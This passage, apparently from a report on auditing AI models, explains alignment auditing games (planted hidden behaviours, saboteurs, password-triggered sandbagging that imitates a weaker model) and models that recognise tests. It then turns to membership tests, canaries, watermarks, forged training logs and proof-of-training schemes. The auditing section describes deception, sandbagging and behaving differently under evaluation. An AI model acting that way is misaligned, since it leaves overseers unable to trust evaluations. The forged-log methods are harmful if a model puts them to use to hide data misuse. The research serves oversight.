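This is a far larger benefit from white-box access than AuditBench found. Part of the reason may be that the investigator could compare the model with an earlier version of it, much as a reference model helps a membership test. None of AuditBench's tools made that comparison.

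But Minder and colleagues suspected that the method was detecting overfitting. Each model's fine-tuning documents all concerned one subject, so the model could lower its loss by always favouring that subject, whatever the input. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and set it to its value in the original model. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tried, so the constant bias towards the subject had been helping there. On unrelated web text, loss fell in two of the three. It rose slightly in the third, but replacing other parts of that model's activations had a similar effect, so the result is hard to interpret.

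If the lean is overfitting, more varied training data should weaken it. The researchers mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding only 4,000 web texts made the traces much weaker. With 40,000 web texts, the investigator's average grade was no higher than 2 for any of the models. However, the models also learned the false facts less well. The loss was considerable for one small Llama model and much smaller for the other two.

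Cywiński and colleagues found something similar with their secret word. For an early draft of their paper, they trained the model without unrelated conversations, and the white-box tools were unrealistically effective. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples as secret ones, and the tools mostly failed when the auditor asked for the word directly.

White-box audits can therefore also depend on overfitting, though not the kind that helps a membership test. Minder and colleagues' method works when fine-tuning on one subject has changed how the model responds to everything else. If a company fine-tuned its clinical model only on letters from an HIV clinic, the activation differences might well reveal that subject, but they wouldn't identify any one patient's letter. If the company mixed in general text to keep the model good at other tasks, it could unintentionally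 remove most of the evidence.

### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Minder and colleagues also found few or no traces in models after ordinary chatbot training, which covers many subjects and aims. Fine-tuning on a broader field left weaker traces that the method could partly detect. A behaviour that arises by accident during ordinary training may therefore be much harder to find in the activations than the planted behaviours were.

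AuditBench provides some indirect support for this. Its conversation-trained models learned from 3,000 demonstrations of the hidden behaviour and 3,000 general conversations, and white-box tools were almost no help in auditing them. Mixing in general conversations may be one reason, but those models also differed from the document-trained ones in other ways, so the experiment can't separate the causes. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to audit than ones that emerge more diffusely.

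Planted behaviours can also be unrealistically hard to find, because researchers often train models to hide them. A developer has no reason to do this with a flaw it doesn't know about. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model.

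Auditors did much worse in a game with deliberate concealment. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than the model is able to. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of them harmless quirks to mislead the auditors, such as using too many double negatives. Human auditors studied the models' answers and activations for 160 working hours and classified only one of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses. They missed one sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models.

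The black-box evidence failed because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model. A good imitation gives much the same answers as an honest weak model, just as a human simulator gives much the same answers as an honest reporter on questions that people can check. A probe on the activations indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, but the harmless quirks also triggered it, and the auditors didn't know which results to trust.

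In a second round, the auditors were allowed to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Training is still useful for finding out what a model can do, because it recovered the hidden ability whether or not it revealed the cause. The researchers had trained their sandbaggers to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and the method may work less well on models that learned to sandbag in another way.

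This game involved only five models and one team of auditors, too few to calculate a reliable error rate. But unlike AuditBench, it included harmless models, and it shows how easily an auditor can flag them by mistake. A patient who claims that the clinical model hides something about her would face the same difficulty, because an odd answer or an unusual activation may have a harmless cause. She needs a comparison with models that are known to be harmless.

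### How much access should auditors have?

Two 2024 papers that predate these games set out much of the case on each side. Casper and colleagues argue that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Black-box tests can therefore reveal a fault but can't show that there is none, unless the auditor makes further assumptions. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

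They use flattery as an example of what white-box access could add. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. However many of its answers to conservatives and liberals he compares, some untested question might still expose a difference. But if no probe could detect from the activations which kind of user the model was talking to, he would have stronger evidence that it does not adjust its answers.

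Cywiński and colleagues' results show a weakness in this argument. When their models refused to reveal a secret, they often didn't represent it in the activations that the tools examined, yet they used the same secret to answer the next ordinary question. Finding nothing in the activations is therefore good evidence only for the kinds of question the auditor has tried, and its strength depends on how good the probe is. The games tested whether auditors could find something, but none tested how reliably white-box tools can show that a model has nothing to hide.

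Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access, because it lets them test the system people will use and so gives more conclusive evidence than the training data or the code. Black-box tests also work on models of any design, cost relatively little and protect the developer's trade secrets. Auditors can run them before release and on situations that have not yet come up.

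The two positions are closer than they look. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal some things, such as what the developer intended, and that auditors will sometimes need token probabilities or other information. They propose deciding how much information is needed by treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor states the claim and how often it may be wrongly accepted or rejected, then works out what evidence would meet that standard. Casper and colleagues would give auditors more access wherever society wants closer scrutiny. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether the auditor must justify asking for the weights or the developer must justify withholding them.

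In the games so far, auditors can find many planted secrets from text alone, and current tools for reading activations often add little, which supports Cen and Alur on this point. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Loss of Oversight* after interviewing 25 experts. They call white-box methods a promising backstop but not yet mature enough to make up for the loss of other evidence.

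The best black-box tools (prefilling, writing as the user and continuing raw text) need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window offers, though. An auditor with the weights can always use them, whatever the company's service allows. He can also train the model, which was the most effective method in the sandbagging game and which Casper and colleagues count among the benefits of white-box access. The strongest evidence for giving auditors the weights may therefore come more from these ways of changing the model's behaviour than from reading its internals.

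Cen and Alur's argument also assumes that a model behaves in an audit as it will in use. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), recent models often recognize when someone is testing them and can adjust their behaviour, which weakens evidence from behaviour alone.

Developers object to sharing the weights mainly because someone might leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tools on the developer's computers, through an interface that prevents them from copying the model. Alternatively, auditors could work at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Either arrangement could let an auditor compare the clinical model with the version from before fine-tuning, if the company kept that version and provides the right one.

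## Planting random data before training so that a test can prove use

Researchers could score the auditing games because they had planted the secrets themselves. Document owners can also plant random data in their documents, provided they do it before a company trains on them. A later test for that data then has a known rate of false accusations, unlike the membership tests described so far.

### Why outsiders can't know the false-positive rate

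Suppose the patient's expert tells a court that the clinical model's loss on her letter is suspiciously low. The court will want to know how often a loss that low would occur if the company had never used the letter. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no outsider can answer this. The expert would have to repeat the company's training many times without the letter and count how often his test still flagged it. He has neither the company's data nor its exact method, and even one training run of a large model costs too much. LiRA's reference models only approximate those runs, because the auditor trains them on text he collected himself.

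The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts known to be non-members and count the false alarms. This measures how often the test wrongly flags texts for one model, but the court needs to know how often it would wrongly flag the letter across models trained without it. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without the letter have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while every other non-member always has a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 never raises a false alarm on the other texts, but its false-positive rate on the letter is 50 percent.

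The other texts may also differ from the letter in date or style. Some researchers reduce this problem by comparing texts from just before and just after a model's training cutoff. But then the test covers only texts from those few weeks, and if the developer last copied their source a year earlier, none of them was in the training data.

Experiments on image classifiers show how misleading an overall false-positive rate can be. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, collected non-members that closely resembled images a test had identified as members. The test wrongly flagged these neighbours up to several thousand times as often as non-members in general. A second letter about the same rare drug combination could cause the same error. Rezaei and Liu imagine a trial in which the accused company discredits the test by showing the judge one such neighbour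 after another. They would still use membership tests early in an investigation, to decide where to look for better evidence.

Tests can also miss real use if the developer has changed the text. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, fine-tuned models on reworded documents and tested for the originals. The tests became much weaker, although the models had still learned the content. They conclude that such tests are not enough on their own when the developer has a reason to hide what it used.

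### One string out of a thousand

A random draw solves the problem of the unknown false-positive rate. The hospital could proceed as follows:

1. It generates 1,000 random strings of the same length and deposits the list with a notary.
2. It draws one string by lot, records the draw with the notary and adds that string to its letters. This string is the canary.
3. Once the company has released its model, the expert computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.
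4. If the canary comes first, he concludes that the company trained on text containing it.

If the company never used such text, the ranking has nothing to do with the draw. Some string has to come first, and the chance that the hospital drew that one is 1 in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule. If the auditor accepts any rank up to *k* among *N* equally likely strings, then

false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

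The probability now comes from the hospital's lottery instead of the company's training, so nobody has to train a second model. How well the model generalizes also doesn't matter. A very capable model may rate some of the strings as more likely than others, but what it has learned about language or medicine doesn't help it predict which one the hospital drew.

The rule requires that the canary be drawn uniformly and that it not influence any other text the company might use. A string that people start quoting would fail the second condition. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest hiding the canary in a web page's code, where readers won't see it but a crawler (a program that copies pages) will. The notary prevents a dishonest owner from testing the model first and then claiming to have published whichever string ranked highest.

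Researchers have long used ranks like this to measure how much a model memorizes. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and others defined a canary's "exposure" as

exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ rank

*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) used canaries of the form "My ID is:" followed by six random digits. A canary that ranks first among the million possible numbers has an exposure of 19.93, and a canary the model never trained on has a one in a million chance of ranking first. But the paper reported the highest exposure among ten canaries, and the chance that at least one of ten unused canaries ranks first is about ten in a million. Similarly, if 1,000 hospitals each tested a model that had used none of their letters, about one of them would see its canary rank first among 1,000 strings.

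### Copies, length and model size

The draw limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect real use. For that, the model has to memorize the canary, and this can be surprisingly hard to achieve. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried it in the full training run of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They generated artificial passages, or "traps", and inserted each one repeatedly into a different public-domain book. For comparison, they generated similar passages that they left out of the data. The model trained on each book twice. A test that used another model as a reference gave these AUCs:

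| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Even the best of these traps, with an AUC of 0.748, would rarely rank first out of 1,000. If it had been in the training data, it would rank around 250th on average. An author of ten books could put a different trap in each and average the ten ranks. If the company had used none of the books, the chance of an average of about 250 or better would be 0.3 percent. But the author would have to hide 1,000 copies of a long passage in every book.

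Traps with unusual wording are easier to detect. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC was about 0.65 for the most predictable passages and 0.8 for the least predictable.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, trained small models on 100 million tokens of text, with the same string of random characters at the end of many documents. Each additional document containing the string lowered the model's loss on it, although there was little further gain beyond about 200 documents. They explain that longer strings also help because the loss is averaged over the string's tokens. The losses on unused strings therefore vary less when the strings are long, and a low loss on the planted string stands out more.

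The canary became harder to detect as Wei and colleagues added other training text, and easier to detect in larger models. As the training text grew to 12 billion tokens, with 256 marked documents, a 70-million-parameter model memorized the string less and less, while a 410-million-parameter model's loss on the string hardly changed.

To test a much larger model, the researchers looked for strings that were already in the training data of BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. They used hashes from programmers' posts, which often contain these random-looking strings of digits and letters computed from files. They compared BLOOM's loss on the hashes with its loss on freshly generated strings. This comparison reliably detected hashes that occurred at least 90 times, with a false-positive rate below 5 percent. One long hash that occurred only 12 times had a loss about ten standard deviations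 below the average for the fresh strings. Two other hashes occurred many times but gave weak results because most of their copies were in a single document.

Ninety copies were enough in BLOOM, but 100 barely worked in CroissantLLM, which had far less capacity to spare for each passage. CroissantLLM trained on about 2,300 tokens per parameter and BLOOM on only about 2. Most current models fall between these two ratios. The kinds of text also differed, and nobody had assigned BLOOM's hashes at random, so 90 copies is only a rough guide for other models.

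These numbers are discouraging for the patient. A code that appeared only in her own letters might have a dozen copies. If the hospital put the same code in every letter, it could have thousands, but a positive result would then show only that the company had used some of the hospital's letters, not that it had used hers.

### Deduplication and other filters

Developers usually remove repeated text before training, which is a problem for a method that relies on repetition. A common rule deletes any run of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere in the data. Shorter canaries are not deleted under this rule, but they can be weak, as the table above shows.

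One answer is to make the copies slightly different. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned CroissantLLM on books with ten copies of each 100-token trap:

| Copies in the data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens changed in each variant | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens changed in each variant | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

When the researchers spread the four changes evenly, the copies usually shared no run of 50 tokens, so the usual deduplication rule would have kept them. The model still learned most of the original passage from the overlapping pieces, much as near-duplicates were enough for extraction in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The AUCs are much higher than those for ten copies in the earlier experiment because these traps were in the fine-tuning data, which was a tiny fraction of the size of the earlier experiment's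 training data.

A developer can also search for canaries. Random strings are easy to find because they are frequent but very hard to predict, which is rare in normal text. Wei and colleagues also tried a less visible mark, replacing some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. A secret random seed decides which letters change in each word. The mark was about as detectable as a 20-character random string, but it became weaker when several owners used it, because the model then learned many altered spellings. Software can also undo the replacements.

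A made-up fact is harder to filter out than a random string or a repeated passage. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented a dish called Heritage Pie and chose its country, meat, vegetable and fruit at random from lists of plausible options, which gave Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya. They then had a language model write many different documents about the pie. In a small sample of web text, these documents passed two standard deduplication filters and a third filter designed to catch canaries. The third filter caught random strings, and two of the three caught repeated passages.

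Cui and colleagues added 1,000 such documents to 100 million tokens of further training for OLMo-7B. The model's loss on the true combination was 5.4 standard deviations below its average for other combinations, and the gap was still 4.6 after the model was trained to answer questions. An auditor without access to token probabilities can ask the model about the pie instead. It named the right ingredient or country 76.5 percent of the time. With 50 options in each of the four lists, the chance that an untrained model's top answers would all match the draw is at most 1 in 6.25 million.

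The documents made up around half a percent of that training text, though, and came at the very end of training, so the same number of documents might have little detectable effect in a full training run. A hospital also could not reasonably put false medical facts in its letters.

### Marks in machine-written text

Some owners can mark their text without adding anything to it. Many AI writing tools can watermark their output by slightly biasing their choice of words in a way that a secret key can reveal. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies a version in which the key and the previous two tokens determine a random quarter of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the tool favours tokens on that list. Another model that trains on this text picks up a weak preference for the same green tokens after the same two tokens.

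To test whether a model trained on watermarked text, the auditor runs such text through the model and counts how often the predicted next token is green. A model that never trained on watermarked text should choose green tokens 25 percent of the time. Over a million predictions, chance would typically move that figure by 0.04 percentage points, so a result of 25.2 percent would be strong evidence of training. The auditor has to count each combination of tokens only once and skip any that the model could have copied from the prompt. Otherwise the predictions are not independent and the calculated probability is wrong.

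Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 questions and answers. When 5 percent of them came from a watermarked model, the test gave a false-positive probability below 1 in 100,000. The auditor didn't need to know exactly which texts the developer had used, since the test still worked when only a thousandth of the text in the auditor's files had been in the fine-tuning data. The test needed token probabilities for text the auditor chose, and a version that used only the model's replies was much weaker.

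If the hospital's doctors drafted their letters with a watermarking tool, the hospital could run this test without planting any strings. But a model trained on the letters may not keep the watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) deliberately trained models to write watermarked text and found that the models lost this ability after further fine-tuning on normal text.

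The probability is exact because the key is random. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in a text with even less predictable synonyms. This preserves the meaning and raises the AUC of membership tests. But if a fixed rule chooses the synonyms, there is no set of equally likely alternatives to rank, so the false-positive rate is again unknown.

### Withholding real documents at random

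An owner who doesn't want to alter any text can randomize which texts to release. The hospital could sort its new letters into pairs of similar ones, toss a coin for each pair, share one letter and keep the other private. Later, the expert checks which letter in each pair has the lower loss. If the company used none of the shared letters, each has a 50 percent chance of having the lower loss. The chance that this would happen in at least 60 of 100 pairs is about 3 percent, and the chance for at least 70 is about 4 in 100,000.

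This works only if releasing a document doesn't change other text. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with Harry Potter. Suppose that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and that "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely. A model that wasn't trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because so much other text mentions Harry Potter. Comparing a newspaper article with its unpublished drafts has the same problem, and the drafts are also usually less polished. Private hospital letters suit the method better, as long as nobody quotes them in other records that the company might get.

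Choosing the data at random makes the test valid but does not increase its power. Alongside their traps, Meeus and colleagues randomly put 500 unaltered books in CroissantLLM's training data and left out 500 others. Two established tests barely separated the groups, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524. The OLMo 2 twin study was more successful with randomly chosen documents, mainly because it averaged over many pairs and had a very good reference model.

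### Checking a claim of differential privacy

Developers also plant canaries in their own models, often to check whether training was as private as they claim. Rearranging the earlier bound, TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, gives a lower limit for ε:

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

Suppose a developer inserts a random half of 2,000 canaries, and a test flags 20 percent of the inserted canaries and 1 percent of the others. Ignoring δ and sampling error, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3.0. If the developer claimed ε = 1, the proof or the software contains a mistake. Because each canary is randomly assigned on its own, one training run can provide thousands of trials.

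A weak test can prove only a little leakage even when the model leaks a lot, so researchers look for canaries that models memorize easily. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, appended a single unexpected token to each of 1,000 ordinary texts and fine-tuned several models on them. In the strongest version, the token was new to the model's vocabulary and appeared nowhere else in the data. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, these canaries had a true-positive rate of 49.6 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for canaries that ended in a random existing token. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the new tokens did worse than random ones, at 28.2 percent against 44.2 percent.

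Those models had no differential privacy. For a model trained with a claimed ε of 4, the audit established a lower limit of about 1. This is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it, since the true value could be from 1 to 4, or higher if the privacy proof is wrong. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a test would have to catch nearly 55 percent of the canaries to establish a lower limit of 4.

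Audits with more access to the model get closer to the claimed ε. *UniAud* (2025) reports that, for a claimed ε of 4, the best earlier audits found lower bounds of about 1.3 with black-box access and 2.2 with white-box access, although the white-box audits needed at least 1,000 training runs. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used an optimization procedure to design canary images and got lower bounds several times higher than before. The gains were less consistent at ε = 1, where the noise added in training hides most of the evidence.

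The most recent of these audits used a larger language model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They tested different kinds of canaries, making 6,000 of each. They inserted a random half between 1 and 30 times each and kept the rest as controls. One kind was real emails. The best kind was emails written by a language model with its "temperature" turned up, so that it often picked unlikely words.

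The membership test worked best on emails that a language model had written at a very high temperature, which were nearly gibberish. Fully random tokens did worse unless each canary appeared 30 times. Fine-tuning had changed only a small set of added weights, and models with more trainable weights memorized more random text. The best canary therefore depends on how the developer trains the model. In some models trained with differential privacy, only the canaries written by a language model left a clear trace. An audit using only the other kinds would have made the training look more private than it was.

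Mitchell and colleagues also audited artificial data. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 new emails, trained a second model on those alone, and tested the second model for the original canaries. The test could still distinguish inserted canaries from controls, though much less well than on the first model. It also recovered the endings of some canaries. A company that trained on real hospital letters and released only artificial ones could therefore still reveal which letters it had used. If another company trained a model on the artificial letters, the hospital's canaries might be detectable in that model.

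## Committing to the training record in advance

Canaries are for document owners who expect no help from the company. A company that cooperates can offer more direct evidence, its own record of what it trained on. But the patient has little reason to believe a record that the company could have rewritten after she complained. To make a training-data commitment, the company publishes a value that ties it to one dataset, and does so before anyone asks about the data.

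### A short value for a billion records

The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so a company that publishes the hash of its dataset in January can't pass off a different dataset as the original in June.

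With one hash for the whole collection, though, the company would have to hand over every record to prove that even one was included. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. The company hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. A billion records take 30 rounds, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. The company publishes only the root, which is 32 bytes long.

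To prove that the patient's letter is in the collection, the company gives her expert the letter's position and the 30 hashes that link it to the root of the tree. He hashes the letter, joins the result to the first of the 30, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result matches the published root, the letter was in the committed collection. The expert receives less than a kilobyte of data and doesn't see anyone else's records.

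Proving that the letter is absent is harder. If the company sorts its records by hash before building the tree, it can show two neighbouring entries whose hashes fall on either side of the letter's. This takes about 60 hashes, but it works only if the entire list is in order, which the expert has to check separately. It also covers only the exact text, because a copy with one word changed has an unrelated hash. Liu and colleagues' models could complete passages they had seen only as near-duplicates.

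Plain hashes can also leak information, since anyone who guesses the full text of a short record can confirm the guess. Companies can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each hash, but then an entry's position no longer depends only on its text, so neighbouring entries can't be used to prove that a text is absent.

Even a perfect proof of inclusion or absence applies only to the committed collection, so a company could still train on records it left out. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) faces this problem in its proposal for a public trust that would license training data to developers. The trust would have to check that a developer had used the licensed data, that it had used no other data, and that the model it later deployed was the one the trust had examined. An independent cloud provider running the model could check the last point by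 comparing the hash of its weights with the one on file. Chan and colleagues concede that the trust could do little if the company uses its own hardware and nobody else has the weights. Showing that no other data went into the model requires evidence about the training run itself.

### Forged training logs

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and others proposed a way to provide such evidence, which they called proof of learning. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, and logs which records it used between one checkpoint and the next. An auditor picks a stretch of the log, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the listed records, and checks whether the resulting weights match the next checkpoint. The auditor has to accept a small difference, because two processors rarely round every number the same way.

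Other researchers soon found ways to forge these logs, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes several. A forger can choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model. He can make up records, or reorder real ones, so that each training step moves the weights in the direction he wants. He can also join the beginning of one training run to the end of another, which hides whatever data the second run used before the join.

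A different forgery applies directly to the patient's case. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, imagined a company that did train on a disputed record and wants to deny it. The company already has its true log. The record appears in only a few training batches, so the company has to replace only those:

1. For each batch that contains the disputed record, the company draws 200 other batches that don't.
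2. It computes the gradient of each.
3. It picks the batch whose gradient is closest to the original and writes that batch into the log.
4. It recomputes the checkpoints with the replacements, and they come out almost the same as before.

An auditor who retrains any stretch of this log will find it valid. In one experiment, the model made 20 passes over 60,000 handwritten digits in batches of 100, so each digit appeared in only 20 of 12,000 steps. Kong and colleagues could produce a false log that passed this check for at least 98.8 percent of the digits, and for at least 87.8 percent of the images in CIFAR-10. Membership tests, including LiRA, usually gave the same result for the forged model as for the original.

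These were small image classifiers with at most 5.75 million parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on a large language model. It also fails on outliers, because no batch of ordinary records has a similar gradient. The researchers proved that, for a simple linear classifier trained on one record at a time, their method can't replace a record that differs from all the others in a certain geometric sense. The forgery is therefore easiest for routine records, which are also the hardest to detect with membership tests on the finished model.

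Kong and colleagues conclude that a company can raise reasonable doubt about a membership test's result. But if a company really did train without the letter, its log looks just like the forgery, so it can't clear itself with a log that first appears after the complaint.

### Letting the data fix the order

Choi and colleagues block this forgery by taking the choice of batches away from the company. They call their scheme Proof-of-Training-Data. The company hashes every record in its dataset, joins the hashes together with a number of its own choosing, and hashes the result to get a seed:

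seed = H( H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d_n*), *r* )

Here H is the hash function, *d*₁ to *d_n* are the records, and *r* is the company's number, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. A public procedure then uses the seed to generate the starting weights and the order of the records. The last records in this order stay out of training and serve as a comparison group.

If the company now tries to deny having used the letter by removing it from the dataset it shows the auditor, the seed changes, which changes the starting weights and the position of every other record. The checkpoints saved during the real run don't fit the new order, and finding another dataset that does fit them is, as far as anyone knows, computationally infeasible. The same rule stops a forger from choosing convenient starting weights or designing records to steer the training, since the forger can't know what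 the weights will be when training reaches a given record. However, the argument about starting weights is informal and fails for simple linear models, which end up with the same weights wherever they start.

The auditor gets the data, the code and the checkpoints. Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so he retrains only a few stretches and checks every stretch with a test that takes much less compute.

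### What a fresh checkpoint reveals

The cheap test depends on a brief form of overfitting. For a record *d* and a checkpoint, Choi and colleagues define

memorization = average loss on held-out records − loss on *d*

and look at how much this rises from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose the loss on the letter falls from 3.00 to 2.90 nats per token during a stretch of training, while the average loss on held-out letters falls from 2.80 to 2.78. Memorization rises from −0.20 to −0.12, a gain of 0.08. The other 0.02 is general improvement, which the subtraction removes.

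The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for just under one pass over 8.8 billion tokens of web text, and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, the model had memorized each stretch of data most strongly at the first checkpoint after training on it. The same pattern appeared in the Pythia models, whose training order is public, and was clearer at a billion parameters than at 70 million.

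This test can work even when a membership test on the finished model detects almost nothing. The auditor examines the records just after the model has trained on them, before later training weakens the trace. The checkpoint from just before gives him a nearly ideal reference model, which no outsider has. Because the order is random, the records in a stretch and the held-out records come from the same population, so the comparison is as fair as the coin-flip comparison in the OLMo twin study. He also judges thousands of records together, which averages out most of the noise.

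To check the order, the auditor can sample 1,000 records from one stretch of it and count how many gained more than the median record in the whole dataset. If the company had trained on something else at that point, about 500 would, and the odds of 600 or more doing so by chance would be below one in a billion.

The auditor can also estimate how much of a stretch the company skipped. He first finds the gain below which 10 percent of held-out records fall. Skipped records behave like held-out ones, so if the company skipped half of the stretch, the skipped records alone would put about 5 percent of the stretch below that threshold. If he finds only 2 percent below it, the company can have skipped at most about 20 percent. In simulations that skipped 5, 50 or 95 percent of one stretch, this estimate reliably distinguished even the 5 percent omission from honest training.

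Together, the two tests used 1 percent of the training data and would add about 1.3 percent to the cost of training. The signal was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The company must also have its data before training starts, or at least receive it in large batches. This rules out reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its training data during training.

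### How many stretches to retrain

The memorization test can't detect records that the company left out of its declaration, because the auditor can't compute a loss on records it doesn't have. Retraining can detect them, because a stretch of training with extra data ends at different weights. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50 percent more web text, or 5 percent computer code, to one stretch, the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring stretches, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy.

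If the company has falsified a share *f* of all stretches and the auditor retrains *k* at random, the chance that he picks at least one false stretch is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With *f* at 1 percent and *k* at 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The formula assumes that the log has many more stretches than he checks, and that he draws his sample only after the company has committed to the log.

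| Share of stretches falsified | Chance of catching one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

For a log with 10,000 stretches, 300 checks take about 3 percent of the compute used in the original training, which is practical. This works well against a company that secretly used a large collection throughout training, but it does very little for the patient. If the company left her letter out of the declared data and trained on it once, it falsified one stretch in 10,000, and the auditor has a 3 percent chance of picking it. Even if he does, one extra letter among thousands would probably change the weights by less than the rounding error he has to allow for. Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations.

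The commitment still restricts the company, because it has to decide what to leave out of the record before it knows who will complain. It could safely omit one patient's letter, but if it omitted everything that might cause trouble, the undeclared dataset would be large, and retraining is good at detecting large omissions.

How finely the auditor compares the weights also matters. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studthe case of a client who pays a contractor to fine-tune a model, as a hospital might do with its own letters. The client publishes the data and the exact procedure. The contractor trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals and posts the root of a hash tree over them on a blockchain, where nobody can alter it. Once the root is posted, a random draw selects intervals for a committee to retrain. The committee compares thousands of individual gradient entries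 with limits measured beforehand on honest runs across ten types of processor.

They tested this against a contractor who nudges the training so that the model gives chosen wrong answers. On a four-billion-parameter model, the attack changed 86 percent of the targeted answers when nobody checked, and just as many when the only check was a version of Choi and colleagues' memorization test. Comparing weights by their overall distance, as in proof of learning, stopped the attack when the auditor checked single steps. With 2,000 steps between checkpoints, the tolerance needed to allow for rounding differences in honest training was so large that every attack succeeded. The gradient check stopped every attack at both settings. These results suggest that relying on a single distance over long stretches of training leaves room for tampering, though they are not a fair test of Proof-of-Training-Data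 as a whole, which also includes retraining.

For a simulated run of a million steps, a five-member committee checking 5 percent of the intervals would add 14.3 percent to the computation required. At that rate, most cheating in a single interval would go unnoticed, so the contractor also puts down a deposit that it loses if caught. The scheme therefore assumes that the contractor cares about money, that most of the committee is honest, and that someone set the limits honestly. It also doesn't keep the data private during an audit, so a hospital could not use the current scheme for real letters.

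### Proving the training without showing the data

Replay methods require the company to show someone its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof removes that requirement. It is a short file that shows a computation had a certain result without revealing the private inputs. Anyone can check the file, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can produce a valid one for a computation that did not take place as described.

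In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues used such proofs to build an audit system called ZkAudit. The company publishes a commitment to each record, and a public source of random numbers sets the order of training. The company proves that it computed each batch's update correctly. The chain of proofs starts from random weights or a public model and ends at a commitment to the finished weights. An outsider can then propose any calculation on the data and weights, and the company publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the calculation on the committed versions. The data and weights stay secret, but the network's design is revealed.

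This covers more than a hash tree can. The proofs connect the finished weights to the committed data, so the company could not have added a record in between. The outsider's calculation can also include a search for near-copies. In a demonstration on 1,020 photographs of flowers, the company could prove for $108 that no training image resembled a copyright holder's picture too closely. A similar search could cover reworded versions of the patient's letter, provided that both sides agreed on how to measure similarity.

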